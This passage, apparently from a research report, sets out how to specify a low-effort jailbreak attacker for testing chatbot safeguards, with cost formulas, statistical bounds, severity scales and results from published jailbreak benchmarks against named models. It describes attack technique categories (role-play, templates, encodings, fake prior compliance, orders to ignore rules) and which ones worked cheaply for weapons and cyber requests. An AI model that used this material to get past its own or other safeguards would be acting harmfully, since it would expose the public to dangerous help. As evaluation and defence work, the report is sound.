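The reply is correct about what a pass proves, but people may still read more into the result. Developers have an incentive to advertise a good result, and a regulator who accepted a pass as proof of safety would make the problem worse. Publishing the baseline beside the result of an adaptive attack would help, because readers are unlikely to think a safeguard is secure if it scores 0% on the baseline and 71% on the adaptive attack.

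Elaborate tests can also give people false confidence. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a human red-teaming exercise with a time limit "could severely overestimate system security", and a team that stopped after six hours would have missed the jailbreak that took the institute seven hours. This is a reason to state the attacker's budget beside every result, including those from experts.

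## How to specify a minimal-effort adversary

A tester told to attack a chatbot "with little effort" might send each request once or spend an afternoon trying templates from the internet. Two testers could follow that instruction and report very different success rates for the same product. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, similarly complains that organisations testing for jailbreaks use different sets of attacks, often without stating them, so nobody can reproduce the results. A written specification avoids this by defining what the attacker has and may do, and what counts as a success.

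### What a specification has to fix

At least nine conditions can change the result, and the table gives an example of each. Most of the examples come from the tests in earlier sections, but the figures for account bans are invented.

| Condition | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Attacker only sends messages to Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0.3% success | Attacker also writes the start of the answer: up to 99.4% |
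| Knowledge of the defence | Attacker doesn't know how MELON works: 76% | Attacker knows: 95% |
| Skill | Random combinations of public techniques: 6.3% are universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 | Combinations picked by an experienced red-teamer: 77% |
| Attempts | 100 altered copies of each request to GPT-4o: 50% | 10,000 copies: 89% |
| Money | About $30 of computing against a pipeline of filters: 33% | About $1,000: 71% |
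| Time | UK AISI's team stops after five hours on GPT-5.5: no universal jailbreak | The team continues for six hours: one universal jailbreak |
| Adaptation | Old attack texts reused on Gemini 2.5: 18% | New texts developed against it: up to 94.6% |
| Judge | A language model marks translated requests for useful detail: 3% | A program looks for refusal phrases: 96% |
| Account bans | Ban after 20 attempts, each with a 1% chance: 18% per account | No bans, 100 attempts: 63% |

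Some of these comparisons change more than one factor. The $30 and $1,000 attacks, for example, also used different methods, so the difference in spending accounts for only part of that gap.

Access determines which attacks are possible. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Evaluators should specify whether the attacker types into a chat window, pays for API access or runs a downloaded copy of the model, and whether the attacker controls the system message or the start of the model's answer.

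The specification should state separately what the attacker knows about the defence and whether they may adapt to it. An attacker can learn from a product's refusals without knowing anything about its filters, or may have read all about the filters but have only one prepared attack to send. The specification should also list the signals the attacker sees, such as a filter's confidence scores.

An attacker can often save time by spending money, such as by renting more computers, so a specification needs to limit both. It also needs an hourly wage for the attacker, so that labor and computing costs can be added together.

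Skill is the hardest condition to specify, because experienced testers can't set aside what they know. Recruiting novices would be more realistic, but it is slow, and their results would probably vary a lot. An easier solution is to limit the tester to a fixed list of templates and set a rule for what to do after each refusal.

Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Educational LLMs*, sorted fifty attacks into three levels of complexity. An attack is low if it takes a single step, little expertise or no inside knowledge, medium if it takes several steps without very specialised tools, and high if it needs special skills, special tools or deep knowledge of the system. But one attack can fit two levels. A suffix from a gradient search takes special tools to produce, but anyone who finds it online can paste it in one step. A specification should therefore describe the attacker,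 including where they get their attacks.

The judge's standard should reflect what the attacker gains. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluators to measure how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. By that standard, an answer the attacker could have found with a search engine isn't much of a success. Some automated judges also accept worthless answers. Franco (2026) ran an automated test of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a jailbreak only if a majority of three judge models confirmed it. Whatever method testers choose, they should name the judge and publish its marking scheme and error rates.

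### What "competent" means

If the attacker is inept, a low success rate shows very little about the safeguard. A competent attacker knows the public methods, varies attempts that fail, and can tell a useful answer from a useless one.

An adversary who knows the public methods knows what someone could find in, say, an hour of searching on a stated date. A tester without this knowledge would have missed the 15-minute attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Struppek and colleagues copied from social media. A list of only the most famous templates would be poor, because developers have often trained against them. MLCommons warns that widely publicised styles dominate test sets, while testers may neglect less visible ones such as encodings. A better list would include a few examples of each kind of technique.

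Changing a request after it fails matters most against separate filters such as Llama Guard 3, where resending a blocked request achieves nothing. It also makes the adversary slightly adaptive, so the specification can keep the effort low and the test repeatable by limiting the attacker to a written rule, such as "reword twice, then try the next template, then give up". The attacker reacts to the refusal but doesn't investigate which safeguard caused it.

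It is easy to forget that an attacker must be able to recognise a useful answer, because an automated test does this for them. When a tester counts a request as a success if any of fifty answers is harmful, the judge picks out the harmful one, which a real attacker would have to do alone.

Suppose fifty attempts produce ten answers that look helpful, of which only one is correct. The test records a success whether or not the attacker can identify the correct answer. An expert picks it out. A novice who can't tell the answers apart has a 10% chance of choosing it. Someone in between might accept a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. If they choose at random among the answers they accept, they choose the correct one about 29% of the time.

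The gap grows when a plan needs several correct answers. If it needs five, the person in between gets them all right about one time in 500, and the novice one time in 100,000. A specification that leaves out this ability therefore overstates the risk from novices, because the reported rate assumes judgement they don't have.

The size of the error depends on the subject. An attacker can often check an exploit by running it, so a wrong one may waste only a few minutes. A wrong step in making a nerve agent could waste weeks, and the attacker may never learn which step it was. Testers can allow for this by making the person or program playing the attacker choose one answer to submit for each request before a judge marks any of them.

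### Three precedents

Cryptographers rate a cipher by its work factor, the amount of computing an attacker needs to break it. They usually measure it in bits, where *n* bits means about 2^*n* operations. NIST requires at least 112 bits in US federal systems. If one attempt in 100 succeeds against a chatbot, its work factor is about 7 bits, since 2^7 is 128.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended comparing the work factor, which is the effort needed to defeat a protection mechanism, with the attacker's resources. There are 26^4, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. Someone who types one every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, but a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second.

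The work factor gave cryptographers a common unit, which lets them choose a key length with a safety margin, but that margin can disappear. The Data Encryption Standard, a US government cipher from 1977, had a 56-bit key. That year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine that could try every key in a day would cost $20 million. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

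Saltzer and Schroeder also saw a more basic limitation of work factor. Attackers often defeat computer protections by finding a mistake rather than trying every possibility, and nobody can reliably estimate how long finding one will take. Jailbreaks include both kinds of attack, so a tester can calculate the work factor of resending a request but not of inventing a new template.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards and firewalls, covers more than computing. Evaluators give each attack points for five factors and add them up:

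| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built kinds 9 |

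A total of 0 to 9 means the attack needs only "Basic" attack potential. The higher levels are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A product can be certified as resistant to Basic attackers only if the evaluators find no workable attack that scores below 10.

On this scale, pasting in a public jailbreak would score 0. The biological jailbreak that took UK AISI more than seven hours might score 13, with 6 points for an expert and 7 for sensitive knowledge. It would get no points for time, because anything up to a day counts as 0. UK AISI regards the increase from ten minutes to seven hours as major progress, but both times get the same score.

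To assign points, evaluators have to consider each kind of effort and write down their reasoning. In smart-card evaluations, they also score finding an attack separately from repeating it. That would suit jailbreaks well, since one expert can write a template that thousands of people paste. Adding the points together is more arbitrary. Four months of work gets 13 points, the same as an expert with sensitive knowledge, and there is no obvious reason why the two should be equally hard to obtain.

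A certificate also covers only the attacks that evaluators thought of. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sýs et al., 2017) reported a flaw in how some Infineon chips generated encryption keys. Chips with the flaw had passed demanding Common Criteria evaluations. The paper estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost at most about $80 in computing, and Estonia suspended the digital certificates on roughly 760,000 identity cards.

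AutoAttack is the closest precedent for a low-effort baseline. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness* (2020) as a standard test for image classifiers. It combines four attacks, three that follow gradients and one that searches at random, and the tester has no settings to tune. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published defences. In all but one case, the classifier's accuracy under attack was lower than its developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

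Because AutoAttack was easy to run and identical for everyone, it made it much harder to publish a defence after testing it only against a badly tuned attack. It worked less well on unusual defences, such as those that adjust the image or the classifier while the classifier is in use. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) wrote attacks tailored to a range of these defences and found that none of the defences was significantly better than an ordinary one.

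Copying AutoAttack for chatbots would also be harder than it sounds. With images, a number limits how far the attacker may change each pixel, and evaluators can check for success by comparing two labels. A chatbot test has no such natural limit, and it needs a judge to decide whether the attack succeeded.

### How severity scales score ease of use

In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone for over two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company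 concluded that developers and governments needed a shared way to rate jailbreaks, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Anthropic rates a jailbreak by adding up four scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth is how many kinds of task it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

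A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high for ease, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Graders assume the attacker already has the technique, since discoverability measures how hard it is to get. A public technique gets the full score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets zero. Smart-card evaluators make a similar distinction between finding an attack and repeating it.

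The scale also accounts for the attacker's ability to judge a jailbreak's output. If a jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert could tell which ones work, Anthropic lowers its score for capability gain. If the gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of how easy it is to use. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples from both ends of the scale: a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

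The draft is weak on retries. Anthropic defines ease by human effort, so running a script that sends a prompt a hundred times would count as easy, though retyping the prompt that often would not. Yet Anthropic also gives many retries as a reason for a low score. Two graders could reasonably disagree about a jailbreak that works once in a hundred automated attempts.

Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in November that the Frontier Model Forum had also proposed a rating system. It grades capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four scores. Other scales put less weight on effort. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, describes a score from 0 to 10 that leaves out the attacker's effort and is based on how many models and vendors a tactic affects, how many subjects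 it works on and how dangerous the answers are.

Both Anthropic and the Forum took the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, CVSS gave vendors and security teams a common language, but for years US agencies also used its scores to set repair deadlines. The scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system can reach, and one study found that choosing repairs by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A federal directive has since replaced the score-based deadlines. A jailbreak score could be similarly misleading, because the same technique is far more dangerous on a model that controls live infrastructure than on a customer-service chatbot.

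Resilient Cyber also doubts that AI companies should control the scale for rating their own products' failures. Under Anthropic's draft, the bypass that led to the export controls would probably score at or near the bottom. That score may well be correct, but it would be more convincing if someone outside Anthropic had written the scale. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that developers dispute the severity of the jailbreaks researchers send them and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

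To measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak, a tester needs an adversary with a budget, because a severity score only rates a jailbreak that someone has already found.

### A complete specification

The specification below is for an invented company that wants to test a chatbot on 200 harmful requests. The specification has three effort tiers, called the Asker, the Copier and the Automator.

| Condition | Asker | Copier | Automator |
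|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Chat window | Chat window | Programming access, user messages only |
| Knowledge of the defence | None | None | What the company has published |
| Skill | Can write a clear request | Can search the web and follow instructions | Can run a short script |
| Attempts per request | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Money per request, including labour and new accounts | $15 | $75 | $510, plus $150 once for setup |
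| Attacker's time | 10 minutes per request | 50 minutes per request | 5 hours once, then unattended |
| Adaptation | Rewords after a refusal | Rewords, then tries the next of 20 listed templates | A named open-weight model rewrites after each refusal |
| Judge | Two experts mark one submitted answer | Same | Same |
| Account bans | On; the attacker may buy new accounts | Same | Same |

The cost per attempt includes the attacker's labour. At $30 an hour, each one-minute attempt by the Asker or the Copier costs about 50 cents in labour, while each attempt by the Automator's script costs two cents. If a new account costs $20 and the company bans an account after 20 attempts on average, bans add $1 to the cost of every attempt.

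If each attempt costs *c* and has a probability *p* of producing a useful answer that the attacker recognises, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so

expected cost = *c* / *p*

The table applies this to some invented success rates.

| Tier | Chance per attempt | Expected cost without bans | Expected cost with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker | 0.5% | $100 | $300 |
| Copier | 4% | $12.50 | $37.50 |
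| Automator | 1% | $2, plus $150 for setup | $102, plus $150 for setup |

Without bans, the Copier costs less for a single answer, but the Automator costs less once the attacker wants 15 or more. With bans, the Automator costs more for any number of answers. Bans triple the cost for the two people who type and multiply the Automator's running cost by 51, because it relies on attempts costing almost nothing. A test with bans switched off would therefore misidentify the more threatening attacker.

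The formula is for a single request, and averaging *p* over many requests before applying it gives a misleading cost. Suppose half the requests have a *p* of 5% and half have 0.05%. At 50 cents an attempt, the easy ones cost $10 each and the hard ones $1,000, for an average of $505. Dividing 50 cents by the average *p* of 2.525% gives only about $20. Testers should therefore estimate the cost for easy and hard requests separately, or report the share of requests that succeed within each budget.

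### What zero successes can show

Suppose the Copier makes 1,000 independent attempts against a better-protected product and never succeeds. Dividing by an observed success rate of zero would make the expected cost infinite, which can't be right. But the tester can calculate how large *p* could plausibly be:

1. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all 1,000 fail with probability (1 − *p*)^1000.
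2. This probability is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), which is 0.00299, or about 0.3%.
3. If *p* were any higher, the tester would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time.

The 95% upper bound on *p* is 0.3%. For *n* failed attempts, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Each attempt costs $1.50 including bans, so the Copier's expected cost is at least $1.50/0.00299, or about $500.

Replacing *p* with 3/*n* in the cost formula gives *cn*/3, a third of what all the attempts would have cost the attacker. Here, 1,000 attempts at $1.50 each would cost $1,500, a third of which is $500. To support a claim that a success costs at least $10,000, a tester would need about 20,000 failed attempts, which would cost an attacker $30,000. A small test alone therefore can't support a developer's claim that attacks are very expensive.

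The bound also depends on the judge. If the judge misses 23.6% of real successes, as FAR.AI's did, the upper bound on *p* rises to 0.39% and the minimum expected cost falls to about $380.

The attempts must also be independent. Sending 1,000 different requests tests more than sending 200 requests five times each. If one request in 100 always worked and the rest never did, a random sample of 200 would contain no working request about 13% of the time, however often each was repeated. A random sample of 1,000 would contain none less than 0.01% of the time. Even with perfect sampling, the $500 figure applies only to the Copier's methods.

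### Keeping the attacker up to date

New methods become public all the time. On Anthropic's scale, a confidential jailbreak becomes more serious the day someone posts it, because its discoverability rises from zero to the maximum. The Copier could use it the same day, but a test using last year's templates would miss it.

Attackers also get better tools. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Last year an Automator could only get prompts rewritten, but now a free model can do much more for them. AI agents have also already improved the search algorithms that specialists write. Lower prices help attackers too.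 If the cost of an attempt halved every year, the Copier's $500 would fall to about $63 in three years with no change in the safeguard.

A frozen attacker, which keeps the same templates, tools and prices, is useful for measuring trends. If a new model does better against it, a change in the attacker can't be the reason. But the model may have improved only because its developer trained it on those templates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data. It is harder to keep attacks out of training data when they are public by definition.

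A regularly updated attacker gives a better estimate of current risk, but the success rate can then change because of the attacker, the model or both. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how models handle harmful requests, keeps its launch results in the original article and puts newer ones on a live leaderboard. Readers comparing the two still need to know whether the test has changed since launch.

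The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) leaves open a similar question about baselines for risk. Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Finding the Log4Shell software flaw would have been a large gain in December 2021 but is no gain today, when every scanner detects it. That makes sense for one old flaw, but if developers always compare a new model with those already on the market, many small increases could add up to a large one that nobody ever rated as serious, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep".

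Testers can get most of the benefits of both attackers by running the old and new versions side by side whenever they update the attacker. Suppose the 2026 attacker succeeds on 40% of requests against Model A and 20% against its successor, Model B, while the 2027 attacker succeeds on 35% against Model B. The safeguards halved the old attacker's success rate, and a better attacker then recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points. Without the 20% result, the safeguards would seem to have barely improved. The tester has to run both versions before the developer withdraws Model B.

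## Published tests that fix a cheap attacker

Four organisations publish tests that run the same prepared attacks against many AI models. FAR.AI, MLCommons and Artificial Analysis released theirs in the second half of 2026, and Gray Swan keeps a running record of its own results.

### FAR.AI's 67 techniques

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is meant for companies that sell access to models on their own servers. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of certain public techniques reliably gets it to give usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. According to Timm and colleagues, several developers already have defences that meet the standard, so a company whose model fails lacks protection that its competitors have.

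The attacker in this test has 67 techniques of four kinds:

| Kind | Number | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request | Presents the request as a gap to fill in a technical document |
| Augmentation | 21 | Makes the model more willing | Claims authority, or invents earlier answers in which the model complied |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the text | Encodes it or turns it into an image |
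| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the first reply | Asks for more detail |

A complete attack, called a variant, has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. If every combination were valid, there would be

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7

variants, or about six billion. (The 18 and the 7 include the option of using no transformation or no follow-up.) Many combinations don't fit together, but more than 100 million remain.

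Most of the techniques come from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that some of the successful ones take about fifteen minutes to find with a search engine. But the researchers seldom pasted in the prompts they found, because they expected companies to have blocked widely shared ones. Instead, they wrote new versions based on the same ideas. This takes more skill than copying, so the announcement's "low-effort attacker" is more skilled than the phrase suggests.

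The standard covers only static attacks. Timm and colleagues accept that dynamic methods, which learn from the target's replies, can work better on well-defended models. But they say that running a separate search for each variant and request would have cost too much. That limit is sensible for a large survey but less convincing as a description of low effort, because some adaptive attacks take little effort, as PAIR did on Vicuna.

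### Filtering the candidates

Both the 1,000 random variants and the 500 that the red-teamer built by hand were spread evenly over the core strategies. Testing all 1,500 on 360 requests against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. The researchers therefore tested each variant in stages, separately for every model and risk domain:

| Stage | Requests in the domain | Successes needed |
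|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

A variant that passes the third stage has reached the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The first stage rejects few variants this effective. A variant that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of at least four successes out of eight, while one that works on 20% has a 6% chance.

The judge probably loses more successes. It counts an answer as a success only if GPT-5.4-mini scores it high enough on compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contains. It missed 33% of the biology answers that humans labeled as successes. Those misses can't be spread evenly, because then even a perfect biology jailbreak would score 67%, below the 75% threshold, and the hand-built variants included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. The judge may still partly explain why the random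 search found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies' filters are probably the main reason, since they blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests to each model before it could answer.

### What the random search found

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which worked in at least one domain. It found none for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The tests ran in June and July 2026, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

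As with the Copier's 1,000 failed attempts, the true share of successes could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300,000 of 100 million variants. The result is good evidence that an attacker drawing variants at random would need many attempts, but it doesn't show that no combination of these techniques works.

The hand-built variants did much better than the random ones against Grok and Gemini but, like them, produced no universal jailbreaks for the other two models. Successful hand-built variants were more likely to work in three or more domains, while successful random ones mostly worked in one. For Grok and Gemini, the researchers compared the two methods' average success rates in each of the five domains and found very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.93 over the ten model-domain pairs. They conclude that expertise made attacks stronger at the same weak points instead of exposing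 new ones.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a low-effort test to find a model's weaknesses. But the expert had to build from the same 67 techniques and give each core strategy an equal share, which left little chance to discover a different kind of weakness. Specialists without these constraints might find one, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours.

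Timm and colleagues also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none. All 17 successes came from the 180 technical requests, which don't state a harmful purpose. The other 180 were openly harmful. This fits the earlier test on Gemma, in which blunt wording got far less help than indirect wording.

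Fable 5's filters blocked all of these plain requests before the model answered. The standard doesn't include harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how often the filters would block a chemistry student's questions, and a model that refused everything would pass.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The prices of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini come from dividing what the researchers had spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and many of the finds may be versions of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tries candidates in random order:

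1. Test a candidate on eight requests, and drop it unless at least four succeed.
2. Test each survivor on 103 requests in total, enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one fairly reliably.
3. Stop at the first candidate that passes.

The expected cost is

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

Suppose an attempt costs four cents and 10% of candidates pass the first test (these figures are invented). The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5, attempts per candidate, at a cost of 70 cents. If one candidate in 50 would pass both tests, the search costs $35. A redundancy factor of two doubles that to $70. With the same redundancy, an attacker who ran all 103 requests on every candidate, without using the first test to screen them, would pay about $412.

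The redundancy factor depends on how many techniques the successful candidates share. The similarity of two candidates is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that either uses, excluding techniques that every candidate uses. For ten equally good jailbreaks, the factor is 1 if they have nothing in common, 5.5 if every pair has a similarity of one half, and 10 if all ten use identical techniques.

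This correction probably makes the estimate too high. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, a random draw has a 1% chance of picking one of them, whether or not the ten are near-copies. Redundancy matters more to the developer, who might fix ten similar jailbreaks with one change.

The table gives the estimates for the two models that the random search broke.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
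|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

The second method changes which of Grok's domains looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as the cheapest, at $24 per jailbreak, apparently by dividing spending by the number of jailbreaks found, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains with a price. Perhaps many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies, which lower the average cost per jailbreak but raise the redundancy factor. Either way, $24 isn't a good estimate of the cost of a first success.

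### The $14,000 lower bound

Where the search found no working candidates, the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers instead assume that they could have missed up to three by chance, which gives a 95% lower bound on the cost of about $14,200.

That figure is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. It's the same for every model and domain without a find, although the four companies charge different prices. It also stays the same when the researchers remove the eight-request screen, even though this raises Grok's median cost from $164 to $925. The random search on Grok made 63 finds at $58 each, which implies a total cost of about $3,700, or an average of $730 per domain. A search that finds nothing supports a lower bound of about a third of its cost, which would be roughly $240 for biology on Grok.

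The $14,200 figure may be based on an attacker who runs the full 103-request test on every candidate at the same price. If so, it is far too high for the attacker in the model, who drops most candidates after eight requests. The counts of 63, 18, 0 and 0 don't depend on this calculation and are better evidence of the difference between the models than the "hundredfold" gap in price.

The researchers also varied their assumptions one at a time. When they changed the size of the first test, the median cost over the five domains ranged from $122 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini. Grok was cheaper at every setting, and the other two models never had a price below the bound. Raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak from 60% to 90% lowered the estimated cost because, although fewer candidates pass a stricter threshold, it takes fewer requests to confirm that one does. The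 estimate therefore partly reflects the cost of statistical certainty, which a criminal may not want to pay for.

Timm and colleagues checked answers for detail and relevance but not accuracy. They point to newer research in which jailbroken frontier models kept their abilities, so they don't expect wrong answers to change the comparison much. Experts also disagreed about whether some of the chemistry and explosives requests were clearly harmful.

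The price of an attempt covers only the model's usage fees. Grok's attempts cost at most about nine cents each, so $102 buys more than 1,100 of them. If account bans added $1 to every attempt, the cheapest domain would cost over $1,200.

### MLCommons and the Resilience Gap

FAR.AI's test is about whether any attack in a large set works reliably. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from October 2026, is about how much a typical known attack weakens a model. It sends each harmful request to a model once as written and again inside each of several jailbreaks, then calculates the Resilience Gap:

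share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

If a model answers 95% of plain requests safely and 80% of disguised ones, the gap is 15 percentage points.

The benchmark has 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. Each request had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 trial models. Among these, the researchers favoured requests that most of the models had answered safely, which left room for an attack to make a difference. They implemented 12 single-message attacks from papers, practitioners and community submissions, and dropped one because the judge couldn't handle it. The attacker can't see inside the model, gets one answer per prompt and doesn't adapt.

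All eight models are open-weight and ran on a commercial hosting service. Across all eight, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%.

| Hazard | Plain request | Under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 14.2 |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% | 8.6 |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 |
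| All 11 hazards | 11.1% | 18.7% | 7.6 |

The gaps were largest for the hazards that models refused most reliably. A tester who sent only plain requests would have thought the models nearly safe on violent crime, though the 1.6% comes from only three unsafe answers out of 192.

Role-play and ready-made templates got unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, small changes to the text and direct orders to ignore the rules worked 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, hardly more often than plain requests. An attacker who picks a public technique at random could therefore easily pick one that adds almost nothing.

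The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones averaged about minus half a point. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or answered in a form that the judge misread, but the benchmark can't show which.

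The DeepSeek result depends heavily on the choice of attacks. Struppek and colleagues had tried low-skill attacks on the same model in May, and these succeeded almost every time. The requests and judges differed, but the counting method probably matters more. MLCommons averages over its attacks, whereas a real attacker can try several and keep whatever works. If 11 attacks each had an independent 18.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 90% of requests. Real attacks tend to fail on the same requests, so the true figure would be lower, but could still be several times the average.

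The judge is a serious weakness. When the researchers compared it with human labels on 859 answers, it marked 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe and 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe. At those error rates, it would mark 37.9% of even a perfectly safe model's answers as unsafe, yet the benchmark's overall result under attack is 18.7%. The judge must therefore have made fewer mistakes in the main test, probably because more of the answers were simple refusals. Nobody can correct the published rates, because the judge's error rates in that test are unknown. The researchers warn against treating the published rates as precise.

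An answer also counts as unsafe if it approves of the harmful act without giving any practical help. That makes sense for a general safety test, but an attacker gains nothing from approval.

MLCommons keeps the attacks, the disguised requests and the judge's configuration secret so that developers can't train against them, though authorised reviewers can inspect them. Outsiders know roughly what kind of attacker the benchmark represents but can't rebuild it.

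### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. It combines five tests of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones of the same type. Four adapt public tests, and the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques.

One of the four public tests, *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), also involves attacks. It contains 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. Each prompt has its own marking scheme of four to seven yes-or-no questions, which should make the judge's decisions easier to check than a single overall score.

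The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias and political preference, where people disagree about the right answer. Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated attacks.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, with whatever protection those include, and runs open-weight models itself without safety filters. This suits a low-effort baseline well because it matches what an attacker would face with each kind of model. MLCommons instead tested open-weight models through a hosting service.

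The index also penalises a model for refusing everything, which FAR.AI's standard doesn't. But a single score that combines the two goals doesn't show how secure a model is. Suppose the score were a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counted for two thirds (the real weights may differ). A model that refused every harmful request and answered 40% of harmless ones would score 80. So would a model that refused 80% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones, though it would help an attacker with one in five harmful requests. Anyone using the index as a low-effort baseline would need a separate figure for the refusal rate under attack.

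### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan runs 17 private benchmarks and has published reports on 78 models. Two measure how well safeguards hold against jailbreaks from people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations, and the score is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The table shows the results for three models from November 2026.

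| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

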